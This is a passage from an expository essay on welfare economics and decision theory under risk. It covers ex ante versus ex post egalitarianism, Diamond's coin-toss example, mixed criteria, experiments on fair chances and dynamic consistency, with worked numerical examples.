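Fleurbaey replies that such reversals would be rare in practice, because few decisions affect only future generations. He also thinks it reasonable to worry about falling below the level of one's ancestors, a concern similar to the idea of sustainability. Under the rank-weighted rules, future generations may take any risk as long as they are sure to stay above that level.

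The comparison with sustainability does not fit every version of the criterion. Suppose past generations had 1, and a future generation can have either 6.5 for certain or an even chance of 9 or 4. Both options give it an expected 6.5 and leave it far better off than its ancestors. With square roots, the certain option has the higher value, 3.15 against 3.13, only because the calculation includes the ancestors.

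### How separability leads back to utilitarianism

One could answer this problem with the restricted Pareto principle from the first section, which applies when some people share a risk and everyone else faces none. But together with dominance, it implies a weighted sum of expected utilities.

Let e(a, b) be the equivalent when Ann has a and Bob has b, and keep Bob's utility fixed. If Ann exchanges a certain utility for a gamble with a slightly higher expectation, the group must approve, and if the expectation is slightly lower, it must disapprove. The expected equivalent therefore has to follow Ann's expected utility exactly, so e must change along a straight line as a changes. The same is true for b. The only functions with this property have the form

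e(a, b) = k + la + mb + nab.

When Ann and Bob both have x, the equivalent is x by definition, so k + (l + m)x + nx² must equal x for every x. This requires k and n to be zero and l + m to be 1, which makes the equivalent a weighted average of the two utilities. Because n is zero, the formula no longer contains the product term nab, the only term that could have made the value of Ann's utility depend on Bob's.

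Fleurbaey regards this as a serious challenge to his own criterion and to inequality aversion in general. The argument from full information does not help here, because when Ann takes a risk alone, nobody can say in advance that the result will be bad. He replies that we do know something in advance when another person is unaffected. If Bob has 2 for certain, the worst-off person cannot end up with more than 2, so a gamble by Ann can lower the minimum but not raise it above 2. This reply will persuade people who think Ann's good luck matters less when it puts her ahead of Bob, but it is hard to see why Ann should accept it.

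Fleurbaey and Zuber try a weaker requirement. If some people face no risk and have the same utility in two prospects, the level of that utility must not affect how the prospects are ranked. Combined with dominance, the two Pareto axioms, impartiality and continuity, this leaves only utilitarianism and a rule that adjusts each person's utility linearly, multiplies the results and takes the nth root, where n is the number of people. The inequality-averse versions of this rule amount to the geometric mean of how far each person's utility exceeds some floor.

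With two people and a floor of zero, the equivalent is the square root of the product of their utilities. Friday's utility then doesn't affect whether Robinson should climb the tree, because it multiplies the value of every option by the same factor.

But Friday's existence still affects how the rule ranks Robinson's options. If Robinson were alone, the rule would rank them by his expected utility. With Friday on the island, it ranks them by the expected square root of Robinson's utility, which makes climbing less attractive. Requiring the ranking to stay the same when people who face no risk are removed from the population would therefore conflict with Pareto for equal risk.

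The floor also limits how averse to inequality the rule can be. With a floor of zero, the distribution (4, 1) is as good as 2 each. With a floor of 0.9, it is only as good as about 1.46 each, but the rule then does not apply to distributions in which anyone's utility is below 0.9. If utility can take any positive value, the floor cannot be above zero.

The conflict also remains if the value of an outcome depends on what people might have had. Harsanyi's critics saw two evils facing someone who wants to give priority to the worst off. Fleurbaey and colleagues think there are now three: irrationality, paternalism and a ranking that depends on people who are not affected.

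### When attitudes to risk differ

So far the same numbers have measured both how well off people are and how they rank gambles. In *Fair management of social risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016) drop this assumption, so that a group can compare people by income, for example, while each person has their own attitude to risk.

Their method starts, as before, by replacing the outcome in each state with an equal distribution that is equally good. Suppose the result is a prospect that gives everyone an income of 4 or 0 with equal probability. Ann is neutral about risk and thinks this is as good as 2 for certain, while Bob is more cautious and thinks it is only as good as 1. The group then evaluates the prospect as if Ann had 2 and Bob had 1, using the standard of fairness it applies when there is no risk.

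Rankings of this kind always satisfy dominance, but they need not satisfy expected utility. If the group's ranking also satisfies expected utility, and its judgements about sure distributions do not depend on people's attitudes to risk, then under mild further assumptions the group must care only about the worst off. If the Pareto principle is weakened to apply only to prospects without inequality, the group can be less averse to inequality. Its utility for an equal distribution is then a weighted sum of people's own von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, much as in Harsanyi's theorem.

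Fleurbaey and Zuber apply this weaker version to unemployment benefits. Christian Gollier argued in 1991 that benefits should rise when wages fall. A concern for inequality can weaken or reverse this conclusion, because benefits that rise with wages reduce inequality in good times. If the group gives strong priority to the worst off, benefits should stay fixed, which insures the unemployed completely. For climate change, the method can justify paying more than a utilitarian would to prevent a catastrophe that would leave people worse off than the present generation, and paying less if the catastrophe would still leave them better off.

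Comparing people with different attitudes to risk raises problems even before we consider inequality. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, describe a conflict between rationality, respect for individual preferences and informational parsimony, the principle that judging how well off people are when they face no risk does not require knowing their attitudes to risk.

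Ann and Bob's attitudes to an even chance of an income of 4 or 0 illustrate the problem. By parsimony, Ann is as well off as Bob when both have 4 or both have nothing. If each takes the gamble, they are equally well off in every state, so by dominance the gamble is worth as much to Ann as to Bob. But Ann thinks the gamble is as good as a sure income of 2, while Bob thinks it is as good as 1. If we respect their preferences, Ann with 2 must be as well off as Bob with 1, which contradicts parsimony.

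The earlier examples avoid the puzzle by giving up parsimony, since their scale of well-being already includes each person's attitude to risk. *Fair Utilitarianism* also uses information about risk attitudes. It keeps Harsanyi's sum but rescales utilities so that a transfer from a rich person to a poor one increases welfare. On this scale, a population with more risk-averse people has lower welfare. Anyone who finds that implausible must weaken dominance or override people's preferences about their own risks.

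### No answer to Diamond

None of the standard ex post rules gives Diamond what he wanted, since each ranks the coin toss level with Ann for certain.

In 2006, Fleurbaey tried to explain why this might be right. In his example, a device carries the name of the person who will get a prize. An impartial judge should be indifferent between using the device and giving Ann the prize directly, because if the name is Ann's, the result is the same, and if it is Bob's, the result is equally good. Since this holds whichever name the device carries, being unable to read the name should change nothing. A coin works in the same way, because how it lands depends on how someone throws it, even if nobody can predict the result. On this view, the toss only creates the illusion that both people can win.

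The argument's weak point is the claim that an impartial judge should not mind whose name is on the device, since how the name got there may matter. Fleurbaey says the toss would be better if Ann had been chosen for being the niece of the king's butler, so he adds that an earlier coin toss selected her. It is then plausible that a second toss is no improvement, but Diamond was comparing a toss with no toss.

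Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave open whether Diamond was right, but they explain what depends on the answer. Following David Wasserman, they distinguish two reasons for thinking that equal chances are fair. On the prophylactic view, equal chances are fair because they prevent favouritism. Everyone knows that Teresa is impartial, so on this view she has no reason to prefer the risky medicine to one that is certain to favour Adam. On the distributive view, chances are something to share equally, and the risky medicine is fairer because Bill could have been the lucky one.

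If the distributive view is correct, the case against ex ante Pareto is less secure than it first appeared. Teresa should then compare an outcome where both boys are considerably impaired with an outcome where one sees perfectly and the other is severely impaired but had a fair chance. She might prefer the second outcome, depending on how much the fair chance makes up for the unequal result. If she does, the Principle of Full Information implies that she should choose the risky medicine, as does ex ante Pareto.

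Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a multiplicative rule that gives weight to such a chance. One version starts from the same adjusted utilities as their additive example, halfway between what people get and what they expected. It adds 1 to each, takes the geometric mean in each state, takes the expected value of those means, and subtracts 1 to return to the original scale. Ann for certain scores about 1.24, the coin toss about 1.83, common fate 2 and the safe share 1.5.

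This rule matches Diamond's judgment about the toss, Broome's judgment about common fate, and Ann and Bob's preference about the safe share. It still overrides their preference if the safe share rises to 1.9 each, and the presence of people who face no risk can still affect the ranking. It is also undefined if anyone's adjusted utility falls to −1 or below.

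## Criteria that count both chances and outcomes, and what people choose

Many people would rank common fate first, the coin toss second and Ann for certain last. Common fate leaves Ann and Bob equal however the coin lands, and the toss at least gives each of them a chance.

Neither pure view produces this ranking, because ex ante criteria rank common fate and the toss equally, and impartial ex post criteria rank the toss and the direct gift equally. The multiplicative rule at the end of the previous section produces the ranking by adjusting people's utilities before comparing them. A simpler method averages an ex ante value and an ex post value without adjusting the utilities.

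### Averaging the two values

The ex ante value of a prospect is the equally distributed equivalent of people's expected utilities. The ex post value is the expected value of that equivalent for their final utilities. The table shows both values, calculated with square roots, and their average. The last column shows the average calculated instead with the earlier rank weights of two-thirds and one-third.

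| Prospect | Ex ante value | Ex post value | Equal mix | Equal mix, rank weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Coin toss | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Separate coins | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| Common fate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Safe share | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both mixes give the order that many people want. They differ on the safe share, which ranks equal to the toss under square roots and below it under rank weights.

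### What the mixed criteria assume

The first proposal of this kind came from Gilboa, Ben-Porath and Schmeidler (1997), in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*. They wanted a family of measures that could include the average of the expected Gini index of final incomes and the Gini index of expected incomes. Each measure in their family takes a set of possible weightings, computes the weighted average of incomes under each, and keeps the lowest result. For instance, suppose the weights are two-thirds and one-third, and either person may get the larger one. The lowest average always gives the larger weight to whoever has less, which is the rank-weighted rule. The mix in the last column belongs to the same family, with weights spread over every combination of person and state.

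Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, ask what would justify counting both chances and outcomes. Their central axiom is a cautious form of dominance. One prospect is at least as good as another if its distribution is at least as good in every state and if every person's own prospect is at least as good. If any of these comparisons is strict, the first prospect is better. The axiom doesn't rank the toss against the safe share, because the toss is better for each person but worse in each state. It therefore avoids the contradiction between ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance.

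This axiom nearly settles the ranking of the three prospects by itself. Suppose the group is neutral about risks that everyone shares, so that common fate is as good as 2 each for certain, and suppose Ann for certain is as good as 1 each. The toss is worse than 2 each, because Ann and Bob expect the same from both but the toss ends in a worse distribution. The toss is better than 1 each, because the final distributions are equally good in every state but Ann and Bob both expect more from the toss. The toss therefore ranks below common fate and above Ann for certain.

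An ex post egalitarian would object to the last step. Ann and Bob's higher expectations never lead to a better final distribution, and someone who cares only about final distributions will deny that they make the toss better. The strict part of the axiom assumes that chances and outcomes both count, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts this.

Gajdos and Maurin's general theorem adds four assumptions:

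- The ranking is complete and continuous.
- Higher incomes for everyone in every state are better.
- Multiplying all incomes by the same positive number changes no ranking.
- If each income is the product of a fixed personal factor and a factor that depends on the state, two prospects with the same personal factors rank according to their state factors.

Under these assumptions, the value of a prospect must lie strictly between its ex ante and ex post values whenever these differ. The theorem does not fix the weights, which can vary from one prospect to another.

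It also makes no assumption about individuals' own preferences, so the attitude to uncertainty is the group's. If the group disliked uncertainty but not inequality, and so took square roots across states but plain averages across people, common fate would be worth 1, the toss 1.5 and Ann for certain 2. The desired order therefore depends on the group being more averse to inequality than to shared risk. That is a natural assumption here, because Ann's and Bob's utilities already reflect their attitudes to risk.

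Gajdos and Maurin add two more axioms to get exactly equal weights. Under the first, giving everyone the same extra income in every state changes no ranking. Rank weights satisfy this axiom but square roots do not, because raising (4, 0) to (5, 1) increases the rank-weighted equivalent by exactly 1 but the square-root equivalent by 1.62. Under the second, a loss in people's individual prospects exactly offsets an equally valuable gain in the distributions across states. This second axiom comes close to assuming equal weights, so it is not much of a reason to adopt them.

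Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, leaves the weight as a parameter and gives it to a person with a stake in the result. His example is a man who finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl and can either go secretly or toss a coin with his brother. The value of a lottery is

V = δU(expected payoffs) + (1 − δ) × (expected value of U(final payoffs)),

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on equality of opportunity. U is the decision-maker's own payoff, minus α for every unit by which the other person is ahead and β for every unit by which the other is behind. Saito calls these losses envy and guilt.

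Suppose Ann finds a ticket worth 4 to either her or Bob. Her α is 1 and her β is 0.6, values that economists often assume for about 30% of people. Keeping the ticket is worth 4 − 2.4 = 1.6 to her. If she tosses a coin for it, the expected payoffs are (2, 2), which are worth 2 to her. The final payoffs are worth 1.6 if she wins and −4 if she loses, for an average of −1.2. Tossing is at least as good as keeping the ticket only if δ is at least 0.875. If β were below one-half, she would keep the ticket whatever the value of δ.

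Saito derives the constant weight from a weak dominance axiom and a restricted form of independence. Under the first, a lottery is at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good in both its expected payoffs and its expected equality of outcome. Under the second, mixing each of two lotteries with the same perfectly equal allocation, at the same odds, does not change their ranking. Unlike Gajdos and Maurin, he does not require a strict preference when only one of the two comparisons is strict, so δ may be 0 or 1, which allows the pure views. His proof also covers an impartial planner who uses rank weights.

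Chew and Sagi (2012), in *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations*, combine the two concerns without using a mix. They start from a rank-weighted measure of expected incomes and add a quadratic term for how closely people's fortunes move together. Their measure can favour both a shared destiny and a lottery between two unfair allocations.

### Do the faults add up?

Fleurbaey rejects mixed criteria in a footnote because, he argues, a mix combines the drawbacks of its two parts. Varying the size of the safe share tests this claim. With square roots and equal weights, the coin toss is worth 1.5. If the safe share is 1.4 each, the toss ranks higher, although both of its possible outcomes are worth only 1, so the mix violates statewise dominance. If the safe share is 1.6 each, the safe share ranks higher, although Ann and Bob both expect 2 from the toss, so the mix violates ex ante Pareto.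 At exactly 1.5, the two options rank equally, which violates strict versions of both principles.

Fleurbaey is right that the mix has both faults, but except in a tie, they do not occur in the same choice. For every safe share between 1 and 2, an ex ante egalitarian violates dominance and Fleurbaey's own criterion violates Pareto. A mix with weight δ on the ex ante value violates dominance when the safe share is below 1 + δ and Pareto when it is above. Violating dominance less often will not do much to satisfy someone who thinks it is a condition of rationality. But if someone sees a real loss on each side, it is reasonable that a larger safe share should eventually outweigh the higher expectations.

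The mix also does better than a pure ex ante rule in the climate example. If the change would take one region from 2 to 4.2 and the other from 2 to 0, its ex ante value is 2.1 but its ex post value is only 1.05. A group that weights the two equally would value the change at about 1.58, below the status quo value of 2, and oppose it. The group would accept the change only if it gave expected utilities a weight above 0.9.

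Gajdos and Maurin give a more awkward case, in which an economy has two equally large sectors and everyone earns $1,000 a month. If the government opens the country to trade, workers in sector A still earn $1,000, while those in sector B earn $1,500 if foreign demand rises and $600 if it falls. If the two are equally likely and wages measure utility, trade raises sector B's expected wage to $1,050. With rank weights, trade has an ex ante value of about 1,017 and an ex post value of 950. An equal mix gives 983, which is less than the 1,000 without trade, so the government forbids trade against the interests of the only people who would bear the risk, as in the case of Robinson's tree. Trade becomes acceptable only if expected utilities get more than three-quarters of the weight.

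No single weight is obviously right for both cases. Opposing the climate change requires a weight on expected utilities below about 0.9, and permitting trade requires one above 0.75. A weight of 0.8 gives both verdicts, but if the numbers were slightly different, the two ranges would not overlap, and the axioms don't determine which verdict to give up.

### Sharing chances in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether people value chances separately from outcomes, mostly with variants of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide something with a passive recipient. Saito describes an experiment by Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni in which 60 subjects could take one euro, donate it to the Red Cross or randomize between the two with equal probability. A quarter randomized. Someone who ranks lotteries by expected utility would never strictly prefer to randomize, but might be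 indifferent. With only one euro at stake and three options, people who did not much care which they chose might have randomized nearly as often.

Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, used a more informative design. Their subjects could share chances of a prize with another player. In the competitive condition, one player's success meant the other's failure, as in the coin toss. In the other condition, the draws were independent. Someone who compares only expected payoffs should share the same amount in both conditions. Someone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of their final payoffs has no reason to split the chances in the competitive condition, since the prize goes to one player or the other whatever the odds. Many subjects shared even there, but less than when the draws were independent. Neither of these views predicts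 this pattern, but a criterion that counts both chances and outcomes can accommodate it.

Other experiments also find that people care about both chances and outcomes. When people choose gambles that affect somebody else, most adjust the risks they take because of the inequality that may result, and most also try to make the chances fair. In dictator games where dictators can buy the recipient a better chance of a prize instead of handing over money, they also seem to respond to both expected and final payoffs.

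People affected by a decision also care about chances. In *Fair procedures. Evidence from games involving lotteries*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2006) studied a game in which one player proposes an outcome and the other accepts or rejects it. Adding an unbiased lottery to the possible proposals changed acceptances and rejections in much the same way as adding an equal division. In a second game, players accepted an unfavourable outcome more readily when it came from an unbiased draw than from a biased one. A theory based only on final payoffs cannot explain this difference, because the payoffs were the same. However, resentment of the biased draw could explain it, and a utilitarian can count resentment. The players' own payoffs were also at stake, which makes their reactions weaker evidence that fair chances matter in themselves.

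When people can redistribute after the outcome, they often do so even if everyone had a fair chance. In *Just Luck* (2013), Cappelen and colleagues let people take risks and then asked the risk-takers and impartial spectators to divide the earnings. Many considered only the opportunities people had been given, but most favoured some redistribution, and many treated inequality due to luck differently from inequality due to choice. Akbas, Ariely and Yuksel (2018) varied whether opportunities were equal and whether people chose their own risks. Participants redistributed more when opportunities were unequal and less when people had freely chosen the risk. Ann and Bob make no such choice in the standard example, so a criterion that fits our judgements about them may not fit our judgements about people who choose their risks.

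### Equalizing the tickets twice

The most detailed evidence comes from Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*. They ran experiments with 702 participants at a university laboratory in San Diego. In each task, 20 lottery tickets determined which of two poor Kenyan families would receive a $10 donation. A computer had already assigned ten tickets, often unequally, and the participant assigned the other ten. If the computer had given eight tickets to family A and two to family B, the participant could equalize the families' overall chances by giving two to A and eight to B.

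Most subjects equalized the overall chances when they chose before the draw. Others chose only after learning that the winning ticket was one of their own ten, which made the computer's tickets worthless. Their most common choice was to give each family five tickets. This equalizes the chances that remain, and Andreoni and colleagues call it "ex post fair". It differs from ex post egalitarianism because one family still gets everything and the other nothing, however the tickets are assigned. An ex post egalitarian would therefore be indifferent between all the ways of assigning them.

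In the main treatments, 239 subjects chose before the draw and were then unexpectedly allowed to revise their choice after learning that one of their own tickets had won. In 44% of cases, they first equalized the overall chances and then switched to five tickets each. They equalized the overall chances and kept that choice in only 17% of cases. Subjects who had already faced both kinds of task behaved much like those who had not.

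The switch undoes the original aim of giving the families equal chances. Suppose the computer gives all ten of its tickets to A and the subject gives all ten of theirs to B, so that each family has an even chance. If the subject will split their own tickets equally whenever one of those tickets wins, A wins half the time through the computer's tickets and another quarter of the time through the subject's, so A's overall chance is 75%.

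Indifference doesn't explain these choices. In a separate treatment, 72 subjects could raise the prize by moving all their tickets to the family they had favoured less. They refused 75% of the time when the move would have added ten cents, and 47% of the time when it would have added five dollars, half the original prize. They did not know which family was which, so they could not have been guarding against their own favouritism. This is good evidence that many people value equal chances for some reason other than preventing bias.

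One explanation for the switch is that people want equal overall chances at first and change their minds later. If they expected this, they should want to commit to their first choice. Andreoni and colleagues let 72 subjects give up the chance to revise. Subjects chose to give it up 41% of the time, chose to keep it 30% of the time and were otherwise indifferent. But those who committed were mostly subjects who had not been revising. Among those who had revised twice in the characteristic way, only 17% of choices were to commit, and more than half were to stay flexible. A second version with 79 subjects gave similar overall figures, with 36% of choices to commit and 34% to stay flexible.

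Another 46 subjects wrote instructions before the draw for what to do if one of their tickets won. In 57% of the instructions the subject's tickets were split equally, and in only 16% were the overall chances equalized, so many subjects were planning the switch in advance. Many said afterwards that they had applied the same principle both times, and some explained the revision as "Same as before". Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude to fairness, though not universal, is to follow a simple rule of treating equally deserving parties equally in the decision at hand.

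The ticket task cannot measure how much weight people give to final equality, because every assignment ends with one winner and one loser. Andreoni and colleagues found similar patterns in a task with a divisible prize, which can in principle measure this weight. Suppose a coin flip decides whether to use the computer's division of $10, which gives everything to family A, or the subject's division. Giving family B the whole $10 equalizes the families' expectations, while giving each family $5 makes one of the two possible outcomes equal. With rank weights, each dollar the subject moves from B to A lowers the ex ante value by 1/6 and raises the ex post value by 1/6. A subject who gives B everything therefore puts more than half the weight on chances, if they are following a mixed criterion.

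The reversals make that last condition doubtful. Someone who evaluated whole plans by a mixed criterion would not plan both to equalize overall chances and to undo that equalization. A weight estimated from a single choice may therefore describe how a person responded to the task's wording rather than how they would trade chances against outcomes after thinking about both.

The reversals also affect how strongly the experiments support Diamond. By refusing a larger prize, many subjects show that they firmly prefer equal chances. A utilitarian can answer that they are applying a rule of thumb without considering where it leads, since the same people leave one family with three times the other's chance. But subjects might recognize this and still think that each decision should treat the families equally. Andreoni and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct. They say that they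 are studying the criteria people use and are not trying to derive the right ones.

They suggest that the same pattern may affect health insurance. People may think it fair to offer everyone insurance at a fair price before anyone falls ill. Once some who declined it fall ill, people may also think it fair to stop insurers from charging the sick more. Healthy people who expect this have less reason to buy insurance.

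## Whether a fair chance still counts after the outcome is known

Many people in the ticket experiments equalized the families' chances before the draw and then, partway through it, equalized whatever chances were left. Anyone who agrees with Diamond faces a similar temptation after a coin toss. Once the coin lands heads, Ann is certain to get the prize, and Diamond ranked giving it to her for certain below tossing a coin. If tossing was better before the coin landed, the group needs a reason not to toss again.

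### The second toss

Machina (1989) illustrates this problem in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* with a story about a mother who has one treat for her two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. Before the toss, Benjamin has her confirm this in writing. When he loses, he shows her the note and demands another toss, arguing that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. Machina expects any mother to refuse and tell him that he had his chance.

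She has little choice but to refuse another toss. If whichever child loses may ask for one, nobody ever gets the treat. If only Benjamin may ask, his chance of winning rises to three-quarters with one extra toss and to seven-eighths with two. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson use this arithmetic to explain her refusal. Tossing again after one side has won gives the loser an overall chance of three-quarters and the winner only one-quarter, which undoes the equality that the first toss created.

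The square-root measure of people's expected utilities also supports the refusal, but only if the group applies it to the whole procedure. Suppose Ann was to receive the prize on heads and Bob on tails, and the coin has landed heads.

| After heads, the group | Score of what lies ahead | Score of the whole procedure |
|---|---|---|
| gives Ann the prize | 2 | 2.83 |
| tosses again | 2.83 | 2.73 |
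| gives Bob the prize | 2 | 2 |

A group that looks only ahead should toss again, and a group that also counts the tails branch should not.

Bradley and Stefánsson mention another explanation, from Ittay Nissan-Rozen, that the winner owns the prize as soon as the coin lands, so the loser no longer has a claim to it. This fits Benjamin's case well, because his mother had told both children what the toss would decide. The explanation would not help if a hospital had drawn lots in private and nobody knew that a patient had won.

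### Myerson's timing effect

In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981), Roger Myerson had already studied how much the timing of a decision matters. He considered rules that pick one allocation of utilities from every set of attainable allocations. A society that faces uncertainty can apply such a rule now, to plans that cover every possible state, or wait until it learns which state has occurred and apply the rule then.

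For example, suppose Ann and Bob's options depend on a fair coin. If it lands heads, they can have either (4, 0) or 1.5 each, and if it lands tails, either (0, 4) or 1.5 each. An egalitarian who maximizes the lowest utility and chooses after the toss will pick 1.5 each whichever way the coin lands. If the same egalitarian chooses a plan before the toss and looks at expected utilities, the best plan is to give Ann 4 on heads and Bob 4 on tails, because each then expects 2. A utilitarian chooses the larger total both before and after the toss.

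Myerson's first theorem shows that only utilitarian rules have this steadiness. If a rule never wastes utility and is linear, meaning that deciding early gives everyone the same expected utility as deciding late, then it must maximize a weighted sum of utilities. His second theorem weakens linearity to concavity, which allows deciding early to raise people's expected utilities but not to lower anyone's. It also requires that removing options the rule would not have chosen leaves its choice unchanged. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules meet all these conditions. Maximizing the Nash product wastes no utility and meets the added requirement, but it is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so it must violate concavity. In some cases, therefore, someone in a group that maximizes the product would have a higher expected utility if the group waited until the uncertainty was resolved.

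In *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) also credit Myerson with the comparison between common fate and the coin toss. The two look the same to Ann and to Bob until the coin lands.

### The charge of inconsistency

Peter Hammond and John Broome have both charged ex ante egalitarians with being inconsistent over time. A theorem that Hammond published in 1988 formally supports the charge. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out the theorem's two premises. An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out the plans it makes. It is consequentialist, in a technical sense unrelated to the moral theory, if each of its choices depends only on what can still happen. An agent with both properties must satisfy the independence axiom, so anyone who follows Diamond has to give up either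 dynamic consistency or consequentialism.

Bradley and Stefánsson identify a further premise, which they call Reduction, that a plan is exactly as good as the one-off gamble that would produce the same results in the same states. Without Reduction, someone could prefer a coin toss in a single choice but rank the matching plan differently when the choice comes in stages.

Hammond did not oppose equality, and an axiom that gives priority to the worse off is named after him. But in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (Mongin 2019), he explains that his work on rational choice led him to agree with Harsanyi that people who don't know who they will be should maximize expected utility.

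Bradley and Stefánsson illustrate the inconsistency with a third person. Suppose the group can give the prize to Carol, who would get 4 from it, or toss a coin between Ann and Bob. Tossing the coin slightly reduces the benefit, so the winner would get only 3.9. Before the toss, tossing scores 2.79 on the square-root measure and giving the prize to Carol scores 2. After the coin has landed, nobody's chances are at stake and the choice is between 3.9 for the winner and 4 for Carol, so giving the prize to Carol now scores higher.

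A naive group tosses the coin and then gives the prize to Carol, so Ann and Bob never had a real chance. A sophisticated group foresees that it would do this and gives Carol the prize without tossing. A resolute group tosses the coin and abides by the result.

### If only what lies ahead counts

The simplest way to consider only what can still happen is to be a utilitarian or an ex post egalitarian. Neither ranks the first toss above a direct gift, so neither has a reason to toss again. The drawback is that both must reject Diamond's judgement that the toss is better.

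An ex ante egalitarian who considers only what can still happen is in a worse position. In the example where the group can replace the result of the toss with the safe share, (4, 0) scores 2 after heads and the safe share scores 2.45, so the group switches. It also switches after tails. Ann and Bob therefore end up with 1.5 each for certain, although each expected 2 from the toss. Through two choices that each looked like an improvement, the group has violated ex ante Pareto, and respecting that principle was the main advantage of ex ante egalitarianism.

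The problem remains even if the group foresees it. A sophisticated group knows that it will switch to the safe share, so it cannot really plan to let the toss stand. It could commit itself in advance, for example by having a machine hand over the prize as soon as the coin lands. It might even pay for the machine, which is odd because the machine would only protect the group from its own later judgement.

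Such a group will also sometimes avoid information. To use a coin fairly, it has to settle who wins on heads before anybody knows how the coin has landed. Bradley and Stefánsson don't think this shows the group is irrational, and they seem right. The group only wants to put off learning the result until it has divided the chances, because once the result is known there are no chances left to divide.

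Timing can also matter for practical reasons. Epstein and Segal point out that people subject to a draft lottery have to make several life decisions before they learn the result, unless the army holds the lottery at birth. An earlier draw with the same odds would let them plan better, and a utilitarian can count that benefit.

### If a past chance still counts

Machina replies by rejecting consequentialism. A risk that someone has borne is gone in the way an eaten meal is gone, and what a guest has already eaten can matter to what the host should serve next. Abigail's and Benjamin's chances are part of what the mother has given them, so she should consider the whole procedure when deciding what to do after the coin lands heads. The right-hand column of the earlier table shows this view. Epstein and Segal rely on the same idea when they oppose a second lottery for people's genes.

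Bradley and Stefánsson defend the view by treating a chance as a benefit in its own right, which the loser keeps. In the example with Carol, the group gives this benefit to Ann and Bob by tossing the coin, and would take it away by ignoring the result. The group need not change the past to do this, because whether Bob had a real chance depends on whether the group was going to follow the coin. A group that gives Carol the prize after heads would presumably have given it to her after tails too.

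Bradley and Stefánsson do not extend this defence to every violation of independence. Someone who avoids risky gambles to escape regret can still escape it by taking the safe option after part of the uncertainty has gone, and so has no reason to stick to an earlier, riskier plan. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore recommend giving up Reduction in the case of regret and consequentialism in the case of fairness. This distinction makes their reply more persuasive than a general defence of sticking to plans.

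However, a group that counts past chances has to leave Bob with nothing after heads, even if the safe share is still available. Switching only after heads would lower the whole procedure's score from 2.83 to 2.52, because Bob would then do well whichever way the coin landed. Bob can complain that the tails branch, which is supposed to make up for his position, does not exist.

The group also has to decide how far back to look. If all past chances count, so does Bob's chance of having been born with an early name, and the hospital that allocates kidneys alphabetically can use that chance as an excuse. If only deliberate lotteries count, the group needs a reason for ignoring other chances. The most natural reason is that a lottery settles competing claims only if the claims existed when it took place. This would exclude the lottery of birth and include the mother's coin, but it comes from a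 theory of claims such as Broome's, not from any formula for expected utilities.

Broome can refuse the second toss without breaking Hammond's conditions. If "Ann wins after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ann wins without one", a group that looks only ahead can still see that following the coin leads to the better outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that this formally satisfies consequentialism but doubt that it satisfies the idea behind consequentialism, because the description of a future outcome now includes what has already happened.

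### A couple choosing a city

Scott Garrabrant, who argued for the Nash product from behind the veil, accepts that it violates independence. In 2022 he defended the violation with an example about a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California next week. California would be far better for him than either city and about as good as Boston for Alice, so they will go there if the offer comes. They have to choose a fallback in case it does not.

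These utilities, Alice's first and then Bob's, fit the story: (3, 1) for Atlanta, (2, 2.5) for Boston and (2, 10) for California.

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 | 10.4 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.5 | 17 | 10.5 |

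If California were not a possibility, the product would be higher for Boston, but with an 80% chance of California, it is higher with Atlanta as the fallback. Mixing both cities with the same third option at the same odds has reversed the couple's preference between them, which violates independence. The equally weighted sum is higher with Boston in both cases.

The product favors Boston when the choice is between the two cities but Atlanta when California is likely, because it responds to proportional changes. In the two-city choice, Boston multiplies Bob's utility by two and a half and reduces Alice's by a third. When California is likely, Bob's expected utility is already so high that having Boston as the fallback raises it by less than 4%, while lowering Alice's by about 9%. Making Atlanta the fallback gives Alice a share of a deal from which Bob gains most.

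The example is also a case that Myerson's second theorem predicts. If the couple waits for the news before choosing a fallback, it will choose Boston and Bob will expect 8.5, compared with only 8.2 if it chooses now. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* makes the related point that no group ranking that satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms could produce the Nash solution in general, so a couple that wants to use the product cannot avoid such reversals by choosing its utilities more carefully.

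### Charging them a penny

A trader might try to exploit the reversal. Suppose the couple starts with Boston as its fallback. It will pay a penny to change the fallback to Atlanta, since that raises the product from 17 to 18.04. If the job offer then falls through and the couple considers only what can still happen, it will compare 3 for Atlanta with 5 for Boston and pay another penny to change back, ending up with its original fallback and two pennies poorer.

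The second sale fails if the couple is updateless, meaning that they follow the policy that looked best before they learned anything. After the bad news they still compare 18.04 with 17. Moving to Boston would mean following the worse policy, so they would not move even for free. The first penny bought a change that they want to keep. Garrabrant extends this to a couple who had never discussed a fallback because they were sure of going to California until the offer disappeared overnight. They can ask what they would have agreed to if they had thought about it earlier, and do that.

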